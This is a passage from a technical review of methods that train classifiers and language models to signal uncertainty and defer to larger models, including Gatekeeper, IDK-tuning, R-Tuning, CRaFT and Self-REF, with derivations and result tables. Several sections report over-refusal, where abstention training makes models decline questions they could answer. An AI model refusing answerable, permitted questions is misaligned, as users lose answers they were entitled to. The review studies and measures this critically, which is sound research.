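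The difference between the two losses matters most for mistakes made with high confidence. A model computes a score for each option and converts the scores to probabilities, and training changes each score in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that score. For Gatekeeper's divergence, the slope for option j is p_j(ln p_j + H), where p_j is the option's probability and H is the entropy of the output. For the cross-entropy from uniform, it is p_j − 1/C, where C is the number of options. If there are four options, the wrong top one has probability 0.7 and the other three are equally likely, the slopes for the top option are 0.41 and 0.45, so both losses lower its score at about the same rate. If its probability is 0.997, the slopes are 0.02 and 0.75, so Gatekeeper's divergence lowers the score much more slowly than the cross-entropy does.

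Gatekeeper therefore pushes least on the mistakes that the model is most confident in, and any threshold that keeps confident answers will keep those mistakes too. Long enough training can still correct them, because small pushes add up. Rabanser and colleagues present the loss as a penalty on overconfident errors, but it fits that description better for errors made with moderate confidence than for those made with extreme confidence.

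### What confidence the loss produces

The loss does not train a model to report its chance of being right. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, gives the confidence it leads to under simple assumptions. Take a group of inputs that the model cannot tell apart, so that it gives the same output for all of them. Hold its predicted option fixed, and let that option be right a share η of the time. Let q be the probability of the predicted option, with the other C − 1 options sharing the rest equally. (For any given q, an equal split also makes the divergence from uniform as small as possible.) The average loss on the group is

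αη(−ln q) + (1 − α)(1 − η)[ln C + q ln q + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(C − 1))]

The slope with respect to q is zero when

αη/q = (1 − α)(1 − η) ln(q(C − 1)/(1 − q))

The second derivative is positive everywhere, so the solution is a minimum. With C = 4, η = 0.7 and α = 0.5, the solution is q ≈ 0.842, where both sides equal about 0.416. With α = 0.1, it is q ≈ 0.392, where both sides equal about 0.18. Answers that are right 70% of the time therefore get a confidence of 0.84 or 0.39 depending on α, which is unrelated to their accuracy.

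Replacing the divergence with Outlier Exposure's cross-entropy gives a simpler minimum, which at α = 0.5 is q = η + (1 − η)/C, or 0.775 in the example. Because q is linear in η, an operator could convert the confidence q back into η, the chance of being right. The table compares the confidences for four options.

| Share right (η) | Ordinary cross-entropy | Gatekeeper, α = 0.5 | Gatekeeper, α = 0.1 | Cross-entropy to uniform, α = 0.5 |
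|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.624 | 0.320 | 0.625 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.842 | 0.392 | 0.775 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | above 0.999 | 0.624 | 0.925 |

At α = 0.5, Gatekeeper's confidence is too high in every row, and an answer that is wrong one time in ten gets a confidence close to 1. An operator therefore can't apply Chow's rule directly to the model's confidence. For a penalty of 4, the rule's threshold is 0.8, which under the same assumptions corresponds to a confidence cut-off of 0.96 at α = 0.5 and 0.46 at α = 0.1. In practice, the operator would have to find the cut-off from labelled examples.

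The calculation also bears on ranking. Rearranged, the condition is

q ln(q(C − 1)/(1 − q)) = (α/(1 − α)) × (η/(1 − η))

The left side rises with q when q is above 1/C, so a group of inputs with a higher η gets higher confidence, whatever the value of α. Ordinary cross-entropy, which leads to q = η, puts the groups in the same order. If the assumptions held exactly, Gatekeeper would not improve ranking, and α would work like the rescaling methods that leave AUROC unchanged.

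The loss can improve ranking only where the assumptions fail. For example, a small network can't learn the right probability for every group, and after long training its confidence on its training examples may be far too high. Fine-tuning may then shift the network's limited capacity towards telling easy inputs from hard ones. The form of the loss doesn't guarantee this, so experiments have to test it.

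### Why the small model loses accuracy

Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a wrong option, 0.4 to the right one and 0.05 to each of two others. Ordinary cross-entropy would strongly raise the right option's score and could soon make it the top choice. Gatekeeper's divergence lowers the scores of both leading options, because both are above the uniform probability of 0.25, and raises the other two. The right option's score therefore falls slightly, even though the model was close to choosing it.

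Another weakness appears when the prediction is not assumed to be fixed, because the model can then lower its loss by choosing a worse option. The loss is zero for a model that is always right with full confidence, but also for one that is always wrong with a uniform output. In the example with η = 0.7 and α = 0.5, the lowest average loss on the group is about 0.18. It would fall to about 0.06 if the model instead predicted one of the other three options, each right 10% of the time.

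Training doesn't reach that solution immediately, because each step changes the scores gradually and treats the current sorting into right and wrong as fixed. But once a prediction has changed from right to wrong, no part of the loss for that example pushes it back. The method therefore has to start from a model that already works, and a small α is risky even then.

Rabanser and colleagues observe this loss of accuracy and describe it as the model "unlearning" part of the task to concentrate on easier inputs. They compare it to the accuracy that other methods lose in exchange for fairness or privacy. The loss can be worthwhile for a small model with a strong receiver, since the large model takes over the hard inputs anyway. But when the receiver is busy or offline, the small model has to answer alone, and it is less accurate than it would have been without this training.

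### The overlap and deferral scores

The paper evaluates Gatekeeper with the small model's accuracy and two other scores. The overlap score measures the area shared by the distributions of the model's confidence in its right answers and in its wrong ones. It is 0 when the distributions are separate and 1 when they are identical. The score doesn't depend on which distribution is higher on the confidence scale, so a model that was always more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones would also score 0.

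The deferral score measures how much of the possible benefit of referral the pair achieves. For each share r of cases referred, it takes the accuracy of the pair and compares it with two reference lines. Random referral gives a straight line from the small model's accuracy p_s at r = 0 to the large model's accuracy p_l at r = 1. Ideal referral sends only mistakes until none are left, so it reaches p_l already at r = 1 − p_s. The score is

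s_d = (area between actual and random referral) / (area between ideal and random referral)

so 0 means no better than random and 1 means ideal. The ideal line depends on the assumption that the large model makes no mistake the small one would avoid.

Both reference lines start from the fine-tuned small model's accuracy, so the score can rise while the pair of models gets worse. Suppose a small model answers ten questions, all of which the large model would get right. Its confidence is 0.95 on four answers, all right, and 0.6 on the other six, three of which are right. Fine-tuning then makes those six outputs nearly uniform, and the top option in each is now wrong.

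| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's accuracy | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Overlap | 0.43 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 1 |
| s_d | 0.57 | 1 |
| Accuracy of the pair at 30% referral | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy of the pair at 60% referral | 1 | 1 |

All three measures of the signal become perfect, but no operator is better off. The measures improved because the fine-tuned model now gets wrong the three questions it had answered correctly with low confidence. Papers on this kind of training should therefore report the pair's accuracy at a fixed share of referrals and compare it with the pair's accuracy before the small model was fine-tuned.

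### Results on image classifiers

Rabanser and colleagues tested image classifiers on four datasets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a small custom network referred images to the larger, standard ResNet-18. On Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and TinyImageNet, a compact network built for mobile phones referred images to the larger ResNet-50. The compact network had learned the task from ResNet-50's outputs.

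Low values of α gave the least overlap and the highest deferral scores, but also the lowest accuracy for the small model. At high values, accuracy held steady or rose slightly, but the signal improved less. Across settings, higher deferral scores went with lower accuracy, and the model without Gatekeeper was often the most accurate. The paper claims a gain of up to 2 times in deferral performance on TinyImageNet. It also compares Gatekeeper, which changes only the loss, with an earlier method that keeps the small model's accuracy but adds a component to predict whether the large model will be right.

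An independent test appeared in August 2026. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, trained Gatekeeper pairs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the same kinds of network. They fixed the confidence threshold at 0.7 for all values of α. These are their results on clean images:

| Model | CIFAR-10: s_d | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: s_d | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
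|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0.674 | 0.752 | 0.496 | 0.357 |
| Pair, α = 0.1 | 0.861 | 0.584 | 0.986 | 0.687 |
| Pair, α = 0.3 | 0.788 | 0.878 | 0.804 | 0.708 |
| Pair, α = 0.5 | 0.743 | 0.900 | 0.748 | 0.729 |
| Pair, α = 0.7 | 0.731 | 0.910 | 0.714 | 0.737 |
| Pair, α = 0.9 | 0.686 | 0.922 | 0.667 | 0.744 |
| Large model alone | – | 0.941 | – | 0.771 |

The deferral scores reproduce the original pattern, rising steadily as α falls. But the pair's accuracy falls on both datasets, so the setting with the best score gives the least accurate pair. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, the pair is less accurate than the original small model alone. The large model misclassifies only 5.9% of the images, so the small model must have kept a wrong answer, with a confidence of 0.7 or more, on at least 35.7% of all images.

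That result contradicts the calculation above, in which a lower α lowers every confidence, sends more images to the large model at a fixed threshold and brings the accuracy of the pair closer to 0.941. Mitra and colleagues don't explain the drop or give the share of images referred at that setting, and they report no repeat runs with different random starting points. The fine-tuned network may have departed far from the assumptions, or the run may have failed. In either case, the deferral score was high but 0.7 was not a usable threshold, so the premise about ranking held in this test and the one about the threshold did not.

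The table does not give the pair's accuracy when the small model has had no Gatekeeper training, which is an important comparison. At α = 0.9, which Mitra and colleagues chose as the best setting, the deferral score on CIFAR-10 is only 0.012 higher than that of the small model without this training. Most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 may come from having a large model to refer to. On CIFAR-100 the gain is larger, from 0.496 to 0.667.

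They also report that the CIFAR-100 pair used about a tenth of the large model's energy and reached an accuracy of 0.744, compared with 0.771 for the large model. But the pair referred 78.7% of the images to the large model, so a tenfold saving is hard to explain. Their energy estimate for the small model alone is also higher than their estimate for the pair that contains it. Their CIFAR-10 result is more plausible, with the pair using about 60% of the large model's energy and referring about half the images.

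### Results on language models

In their language experiments, Rabanser and colleagues used two of Google's 2024 Gemma models. Gemma 2B, which has 2 billion parameters, referred questions to the larger Gemma 7B. The researchers fine-tuned both models in the ordinary way on each test's training questions, then applied Gatekeeper to Gemma 2B on the same questions, and measured the results on questions held out from training.

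The tests were ARC, school science questions split into easy and challenge sets; MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects; and GSM8K, arithmetic word problems. As with images, low α improved the separation of right from wrong answers and the deferral score but lowered accuracy, while high α preserved accuracy but improved the signal only a little.

The headline claims are a sevenfold gain in deferral performance on ARC-easy and a tenfold gain on ARC-challenge. A workshop version gives "10×" for the two together. These multiples depend on the starting score. The deferral score can't exceed 1, so a tenfold gain requires a starting score of 0.1 or less, and a sevenfold gain requires about 0.14 or less. Before Gatekeeper, the entropy of Gemma 2B's answers was therefore barely better than random at choosing which questions to refer. A rise from 0.05 to 0.5 would be a tenfold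 gain and a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 only a 1.8-fold gain, even though the first would leave half of the possible benefit unused. The paper shows the scores for the individual tests only as plots.

Two of the comparisons used instructions instead of training. One added "Respond with low confidence if you are uncertain" to the question, and the other told the model to answer "N" if it was uncertain. Neither reliably improved the signal. The model often stayed overconfident and failed to answer "N" when it was wrong. The workshop version also compares Gatekeeper with an earlier method that bases referral on token-level uncertainty without changing the small model, and reports that Gatekeeper did better.

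These are weak baselines for a method that trains on labelled answers. The natural comparison would be a probe on the hidden states, which uses the same kind of labels and leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, but the paper doesn't include one, nor does it include P(True) or semantic entropy. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly measure improvement over a single untuned baseline and that they did not test many families of language model. Mitra and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so the evidence for Gatekeeper on language still comes from the original experiments with small models from 2024. Models released since then make fewer mistakes on such tests and may start with better confidence, which would leave less room for large relative gains.

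The paper's final experiments use PaliGemma, a family of models that take an image and a text prompt and produce text. A version with 1 billion parameters referred inputs to one with 7 billion. The paper says referral happens when entropy is low, but presumably it means negative entropy. On two question-answering datasets, the results followed the earlier pattern. The instruction-based comparisons were impossible because PaliGemma returned no response to the altered prompts.

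Rabanser and colleagues also tested Gatekeeper on two more datasets, which required captions for photographs and mobile app screens. Because a caption has no single right wording, they used Gemini, a larger Google model, to judge whether each caption meant the same as the reference. They used the probability of Gemini's answer as a score between 0 and 1. Gatekeeper raised the correlation between this score and the small model's confidence, and improved referral. This is the paper's best evidence that the method can work on open-ended text, although Gemini's judgements can be wrong.

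### When a different token is not an error

Gemini judged whole captions, but Gatekeeper's training loss compares the output with the reference one token at a time and counts any difference as a mistake. If the reference answer is "The capital is Paris" and the model's most probable first token is "Paris", the loss pushes the distribution at that position towards uniform, even though the model was about to give the right answer. The model then becomes less confident wherever several wordings are possible, whether or not it can answer correctly.

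This does less harm on ARC and MMLU, where the answer can be as short as a letter. A worked solution to an arithmetic problem can be worded and ordered in many valid ways, so mismatches with the reference will include harmless variation as well as real errors, and the loss treats both the same way. Ordinary cross-entropy also penalizes a rewording, but it teaches the model the reference's wording, whereas Gatekeeper only lowers the model's confidence.

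Averaging the entropy over an answer creates the reverse problem, because many easy tokens can hide high entropy at the one that decides whether the answer is right. Suppose "The capital of Australia is Sydney" has seven tokens, counting the full stop, and the model's entropy is 1.5 at "Sydney" and 0.1 at the other six. The average is 0.3. A right answer that could be worded differently at every position might have an entropy of 0.5 throughout, so its average would be higher. If the system refers answers whose average is above 0.4, it will refer the right answer and keep the wrong one.

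Training also differs from use because language models usually learn to predict each token of a reference text from the correct tokens before it, whereas in use they continue from their own output. A model that makes an arithmetic error in the first line may carry out every later step correctly on the wrong number, with low entropy throughout. If Gatekeeper's training follows the usual practice, it never includes such continuations.

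A uniform target also makes less sense over a large vocabulary than over a few answer options. A model that has learned nothing about a four-option question might sensibly give each option 25%, but a uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens gives a rare chemical name the same probability as "the", which is wrong in almost any sentence. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that when some classes are more common than others, the target could match their frequencies, although a uniform target worked well enough on their datasets. Gatekeeper keeps the uniform target for tokens, whose frequencies differ far more.

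As a rough guide, the earlier calculation gives a token that is right 70% of the time a probability of 0.24 with 50,000 options and α = 0.5, compared with 0.84 with four options. With 50,000 options and α = 0.1, the probability is about 0.035. A system that always takes the most probable token would still choose it. At α = 0.5, a system that samples tokens according to their probabilities would choose one of the other 49,999 about three times in four and probably write nonsense. These probabilities apply at the loss's minimum, and brief fine-tuning may stop well short of it. Still, anyone who uses the loss on a language model should check the model's text as well as its confidence.

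It is also not entirely clear what the Gemma experiments send to the larger model. The workshop version describes sending uncertain tokens, while the longer version describes sending sequences of tokens. The confidence score averages over a whole sequence, which fits the longer version's description.

An alternative signal is whether the outputs of several models agree in meaning. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith use this signal in *Training-Free Semantic Deferrals for Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, without training any of the models. They found that it indicated when to refer better than token-level confidence did across translation, summarization, question answering and reading comprehension. It requires several generations per question, whereas Gatekeeper's signal takes almost no extra computation after training.

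Also, neither signal measures whether the receiver will do any better. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, 2023) shows that the small model's confidence can be a poor guide to referral when the receiver is a specialist that works well on only some inputs.

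## Special tokens and written "I don't know" answers

Gatekeeper spreads a model's probability over its existing vocabulary, and the operator uses the shape of that distribution as the warning. Other methods train the model to write a specific warning when it is likely to be wrong, either a new token or a sentence. These methods need training examples of when to write the warning, and most of their failures come from how researchers choose and label those examples.

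### IDK-tuning

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, add one token, IDK, to a pretrained model's vocabulary and then continue training the model on ordinary text. This requires no questions or grading, because the next token in the text serves as the correct answer.

At each position, the method compares the model's most probable token with the token that actually follows. If they match, the whole target goes to the correct token, as usual. If they differ, a share λ of the target moves to IDK:

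λ = Π × (1 − p(correct token)/p(top token))

Π caps the share of the target that can move to IDK, and Cohen and colleagues set it at 0.5. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 and its top token 0.5. Then λ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.2/0.5) = 0.3, so the correct token keeps 0.7 of the target and IDK gets 0.3. The loss is −0.7 ln p(correct token) − 0.3 ln p(IDK). Because at least half the target stays on the correct token, the model keeps learning from its mistakes, unlike under Gatekeeper.

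The paper calls λ the uncertainty factor, but it measures how far the correct token's probability falls below the top token's. A model that gives 0.31 to a wrong token and 0.30 to the correct one is very unsure, yet λ is 0.016. With 0.95 on a wrong token and 0.01 on the correct one, λ is 0.495. Training therefore pushes the model hardest towards IDK on confident mistakes, where Gatekeeper's divergence pushes least.

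Because of the cap, IDK never gets more of the target than the correct token at any one position. It can still become the most probable token where many continuations are possible, as a calculation (not in the paper) shows. If one token follows a phrase 10% of the time, 90 others follow it 1% of the time each, and the model's probabilities match these shares, then λ is 0.45 whenever one of the 90 comes next. Averaged over all continuations, the target gives IDK about 0.41 and the most common token 0.10.

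At many positions in ordinary text, several next words are acceptable even though no fact is involved. For example, dozens of nouns could equally well follow "She bought a". Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the loss only to tokens such as names. When they tested the model on writing summaries, they ignored the IDK token because it was likely to appear somewhere in a long text.

Finally, the method penalizes needless use of IDK. When the model's top token is correct, the loss adds −ln(1 − p(IDK)), which is 0.11 if IDK has a probability of 0.1 and 0.69 if it has a probability of 0.5. Without the cap and the penalty, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on IDK everywhere.

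### What IDK-tuning gains and loses

The largest model Cohen and colleagues tested was Mistral-7B, from 2023, which they trained on a further billion tokens. Their tests included TriviaQA (trivia questions) and PopQA (questions about facts such as a person's occupation), both reworded as sentences to complete. Precision is the share of answered questions that the model gets right, and recall is the share of all questions that it gets right. The table adds coverage to the paper's figures. This is the share of questions the model answers, calculated by dividing recall by precision. All values are percentages.

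| Method | PopQA: precision | PopQA: recall | PopQA: coverage | TriviaQA: precision | TriviaQA: recall | TriviaQA: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.5 | 35.5 | 100 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 100 |
| Threshold on first token's probability | 64.6 | 20.6 | 32 | 70.4 | 41.1 | 58 |
| P(True) | 40.3 | 29.0 | 72 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 81 |
| Semantic entropy | 68.7 | 20.4 | 30 | 68.5 | 52.5 | 77 |
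| IDK-tuning | 78.1 | 20.5 | 26 | 72.5 | 52.0 | 72 |

On PopQA, precision more than doubled, but the tuned model answered only about a quarter of the questions and gave about 42% fewer right answers. On TriviaQA, precision rose from 52.0 to 72.5 and recall did not fall. The training probably changed some of the model's answers, and newly right answers offset the right answers it lost. If the answers had stayed the same, every withheld answer would have been wrong. In a sample of 200 wrong outputs from the tuned model across the test sets, 9% were on questions that the original model had answered correctly.

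IDK-tuning gives about as many right answers as semantic entropy and fewer wrong ones. On PopQA, it gives wrong answers to 5.7% of all questions, compared with 9.3% for semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, the figures are 19.7% and 24.1%. However, the semantic entropy baseline is a simplified version that answers only if more than half of the sampled answers agree in meaning, so it has no threshold to tune. Cohen and colleagues also did not test a probe. IDK-tuning is more practical than semantic entropy because it needs only one generation per question.

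They also trained Mistral-7B on the same text with the ordinary loss. Its scores barely moved, so new knowledge does not explain the gain.

The method failed on the two smallest Pythia models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, and their recall collapsed. The new token's starting probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss and the updates enormous. The models' outputs then drifted towards a uniform distribution, and at the worst point the 160-million-parameter model predicted no token correctly. Cohen and colleagues think a better starting value for the token might prevent this, but they did not try it.

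### R-Tuning

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) trains on questions with known answers, whereas IDK-tuning trains on running text. The model first answers every training question once, and the researchers then write a new training text for each question based on whether the model was right. For a question the model missed, the text might read "What is the capital of Burkina Faso? Ouagadougou. Are you sure you answered accurately? I am unsure." For a question it got right, the text ends with "I am sure". Fine-tuning on these texts uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss. In another variant, the expression of uncertainty replaces the answer.

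These training texts always give the correct answer, even when they end with "I am unsure", so they never include one of the model's own mistakes followed by an admission of doubt. The model can learn only which kinds of question and answer go with "unsure". In use, however, it has to apply the word to its own answer, which may be wrong.

The paper measures performance by average precision (AP). For each right answer, AP takes the share of right answers among all answers given with at least as much confidence, then averages these shares. With LLaMA-13B, a model from 2023, R-Tuning reached an AP of 68.9 on MMLU subjects from the training data, compared with 51.9 for ordinary fine-tuning, and 77.4 compared with 67.4 on other subjects. A model with 3 billion parameters scored about 25 with either method, roughly what guessing gives on four-option questions. LLaMA-7B did worse with R-Tuning on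 one set of unfamiliar factual questions (74.6 compared with 78.1). AP rises when a model gets more answers right, as well as when its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, and it does not compare error rates when each model answers the same share of questions.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues also tested models on questions with false premises or invented concepts. R-Tuned models refused 87% to 99% of them, while ordinarily fine-tuned models refused 1% to 35%. But the test sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

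One variant sorts the questions without reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the least consistent answers get the "unsure" ending. AP was usually somewhat higher with this variant. However, a mistake that the model makes consistently gets labelled "sure".

### How the labels cause over-refusal

A model trained on such labels often declines questions that it could have answered. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that accuracy over all TriviaQA questions fell from 45.1% to 28.6% after this training. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it fell from 24.7% to 15.9%. They attribute the problem to labels that go out of date and to similar questions with opposite labels.

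The labels record which questions the model could answer before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes which ones it can answer. R-Tuning's training texts even supply the answer the model lacked, just before the word "unsure". A model may also be marked wrong at the start only because it words its answer differently from the reference, and a few hundred examples will teach it the expected form. Zhu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a trial round of training on MMLU questions that it already answered correctly and with certainty. Among questions where the right option had started with a probability below 0.5, that probability rose for 69%. This is an upper limit on the share of these questions whose labels became outdated, since even a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts. Reinforcement learning largely avoids this problem because it scores the model's current answers.

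When similar questions have opposite labels, a model can learn to refuse by topic or phrasing. If it cannot tell which chemistry questions it will get wrong, the best it can do in training is learn how often chemistry questions are labeled "I don't know". Learning this frequency would be harmless if the operator read the probability the model gives to "I don't know", but a model that writes whichever response is more probable will answer all the chemistry questions or refuse them all.

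The mix of training examples then determines whether the model answers or refuses. Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" examples for every answered one. Llama 3 8B gets about two-thirds of TriviaQA right, so a random sample would have had roughly two answered examples for each "I don't know". Going from 2:1 to 1:4 multiplies the odds of refusal by eight. If the model knows 80% of the answers on a topic, the odds in favour of refusing become 0.25 × 8, or two to one, and a model that recognizes only the topic will refuse every question on it. On these assumptions, it declines whenever its chance of being right is below 8/9. Under Chow's rule, that threshold suits a penalty of 8 for each wrong answer, although nobody chose that penalty.

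Their own method, CRaFT, drops missed questions on which the model improved during the trial round. It then labels the remaining questions "I don't know" where the model was least certain. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B as percentages of all questions. Refusals make up nearly all of the remainder. The training questions for the last two columns came from TriviaQA.

| Method | MMLU: right | MMLU: wrong | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: wrong |
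|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 33.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 | 40.3 | 59.7 |
| Instruction to say "I don't know" | 50.0 | 17.0 | 53.9 | 20.8 | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| R-Tuning-style labels | 63.9 | 21.6 | 45.4 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 25.6 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 43.5 | 10.9 | 19.0 | 27.5 |

On MMLU and TriviaQA, CRaFT gives fewer right answers than the R-Tuning-style labels, although Zhu and colleagues present it as a fix for over-refusal. It does lose fewer right answers for each wrong answer it avoids. On MMLU it gives up 10.6 points of right answers to avoid 12.0 points of wrong ones, which is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least 0.9 times the credit for a right one. CRaFT picks the least certain mistakes for its "I don't know" examples and so leaves out the confident ones, which a threshold on the original model's confidence would miss too.

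On Natural Questions, the model with R-Tuning-style labels declined to answer more than half the questions. It was right on 40% of those it answered, the same as the original model when it answered everything. Ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA also cut right answers on Natural Questions, to 21.0%, so refusals do not fully explain the drop.

### Self-REF's confidence tokens

*Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2024) introduces Self-REF, a method that fine-tunes a model to write a "confident" or "unconfident" token after its answer. The model first answers the training questions, and each answer gets the confident token if it was right and the unconfident token if it was wrong. For wrong answers, the training loss covers only the unconfident token, so that the model does not learn the answers themselves. Referral worked less well without this step.

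After training, the confidence score is

P(confident)/(P(confident) + P(unconfident))

If the two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. This resembles P(True), except that the model has been trained in what to answer. The score may differ from the chance that the answer is right, because the developer can drop some of the wrong answers from the training data. For example, if 70% of a group of answers are right and the developer drops half of the wrong ones, the model learns a score of about 0.82 for that group. Setting the threshold from labelled examples corrects for this.

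Chuang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B refer its least confident answers to Llama 3 70B, and measured the smallest share of answers it had to refer for the pair to be about as accurate as the large model alone.

| Signal from Llama 3 8B | MMLU | OpenbookQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-REF | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |
| Answer probability after ordinary fine-tuning | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
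| Answer probability without fine-tuning | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |

OpenbookQA contains school science questions, and MedQA contains questions from medical board exams. The middle row is the fair comparison, because the small model was trained on each task and the large one was not. Self-REF's advantage over that row is large on the multiple-choice tests and small on GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution. With Mistral-7B as the small model, Self-REF needed between 50% and 75%.

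Calibration did not predict these results. On MMLU, the ordinary fine-tuned model had a better Brier score than Self-REF (0.206 against 0.320) but needed more than twice as many referrals. Self-REF's reported ECE of 0.040 on the same test is hard to reconcile with its Brier score, because with an ECE that low, the Brier score can be at most 0.29, ignoring variation within bins. The routing shares are better evidence for the method than the calibration figures.

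Self-REF's confidence signals can also reflect a question's topic. In the paper's examples, the small model was overconfident on a question about processor design and underconfident on a history question with a long passage, even though it had answered the history question correctly. When the researchers trained Self-REF on OpenbookQA and tested it on MMLU, the share of questions that Llama 3 8B needed to refer rose from about 40% to 70%. They call the loss slight, which describes Mistral-7B's increase (70% to 75%) better than Llama's.

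### Which training examples create or erode abstention

Developers rarely fine-tune a model on abstention alone. Most fine-tuning data consists of general instructions and replies, and a few of the replies happen to contain a refusal or a confident answer to an impossible question. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions to find the training examples that most affect abstention. These functions estimate how a small increase in the weight of one training example would change a chosen quantity, in this case the average log-probability that the model gives to abstaining replies on 300 questions it should not answer.

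They ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples in this way for each of four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and took the 1,600 (2.5%) at each end. In one example predicted to strengthen abstention, the user asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant declined. In one predicted to weaken it, the user asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the assistant compared them anyway.

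Luo and colleagues then retrained each model from the same starting point with the selected examples deleted, counted double or rewritten. Deletion and double counting had weak, inconsistent effects, and sometimes changed abstention in the wrong direction. Rewriting the replies as abstentions made the model abstain more often on unanswerable questions, and rewriting them as compliant replies made it abstain less often. Both effects were larger than when randomly chosen examples were rewritten in the same way. The compliant replies were stock phrases like "I am ready to help", not real answers, so the experiment does not show how much ordinary wrong answers reduce abstention.

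Rewriting the examples predicted to weaken abstention led the largest model, OLMo2-7B, to decline 63% of unanswerable questions, up from 47%. The share of its abstentions that were justified fell from 77% to 68%, a drop that the paper calls minor, and overall accuracy stayed at 70%. These figures imply that the model declined about 24% of answerable questions, up from about 11%. The gap between the two rates grew only from about 36 to 39 percentage points, so most of the change was a greater readiness to abstain on both kinds of question.

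The effect was strongest for questions with no known answer and questions with false premises, which made up most of the 300 used for the ranking, and much smaller for subjective and underspecified ones. This fits the suspicion that fine-tuning teaches models to abstain based on the type of question. It also limits what we can conclude about referral from the study, because a model can get answerable questions wrong too.

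### What a token, a sentence and a probability allow

Software can detect a special token without interpreting any text, and can stop the answer as soon as the token appears. But the model may express the same doubt in ordinary words. Cohen and colleagues sampled 200 wrong outputs from their tuned Mistral-7B, and in 16% of them the model wrote a word such as "unknown" or "mystery" instead of the token. A system that looks only for the token would show users those words as answers.

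Users can read a written "I don't know," and it works through services that return only text. It can also give a reason, so the system can return a question with a false premise to the user and send a hard one to a stronger model. But it can be worded in many ways, and the system has to recognize it. Luo and colleagues needed another language model to judge whether a reply was an abstention, which adds computation and another source of error.

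A graded probability lets the operator fit referrals to the receiver's capacity. On 1,000 PopQA questions, the IDK-tuned Mistral-7B would refer about 740. If the receiver can handle only 200, the operator can't tell from the token alone which ones to send. With a score like Self-REF's, the operator sends the 200 least confident answers. This requires access to the token probabilities. A model can instead write its confidence as a number, but Chuang and colleagues found that when models are prompted to do this without training, the numbers cluster around a few values. A slight change in the threshold may then change the number of referrals by hundreds or not at all.

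IDK takes the place of an answer, while Self-REF's token comes after one. With Self-REF, an operator can therefore keep the referred answers, check later how many were right, and lower the threshold if the system is referring too many correct ones.

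## Training a model to report its probability of being right

An operator can apply Chow's rule directly to a model's reported confidence only if it matches the true probability that the answer is right. Self-REF's score is not guaranteed to match that probability. Developers train models to report it in two ways. In supervised learning, they grade the model's answers and then train a predictor of those grades. In reinforcement learning, the model states a confidence with each answer and receives a reward that depends on both.

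### Learning from graded answers

The supervised method starts with questions that have known answers. The model answers them, a grader marks each answer 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), and a predictor learns to estimate the mark. The predictor can be a probe on the model's hidden states, an extra output layer (a head), or the model itself, fine-tuned to write a number. Training usually minimizes cross-entropy or squared error. Both losses are strictly proper, so when the predictor can't tell a group of answers apart, its best estimate for each is the share of the group that is right.

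Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. P(IK) doesn't depend on any particular answer, so an operator could use it to refer a question before the model has written anything, but it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. The predictions partly generalized to new kinds of task but were less well calibrated on them. They rose when the prompt contained a relevant source text or a hint for solving a maths problem, so they depended on more than the topic of the question.

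Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a probability of being right beside each of its answers to elementary mathematics problems. The problems that were hard for GPT-3 differed from those that are hard for people, so it couldn't succeed by imitating human expressions of doubt. The probabilities remained reasonably well calibrated on types of question absent from the training data. They also contained information beyond that in GPT-3's token probabilities.

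*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) found that prompting alone was not enough for good calibration, but training on a thousand graded examples was enough to beat the baseline methods. Good performance required changing the model's internal features, which the researchers did with little compute using LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights. The estimates generalized well. Many models could also estimate the uncertainty of other models, so part of the signal must lie in the question and answer themselves.

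### When the model makes too few mistakes

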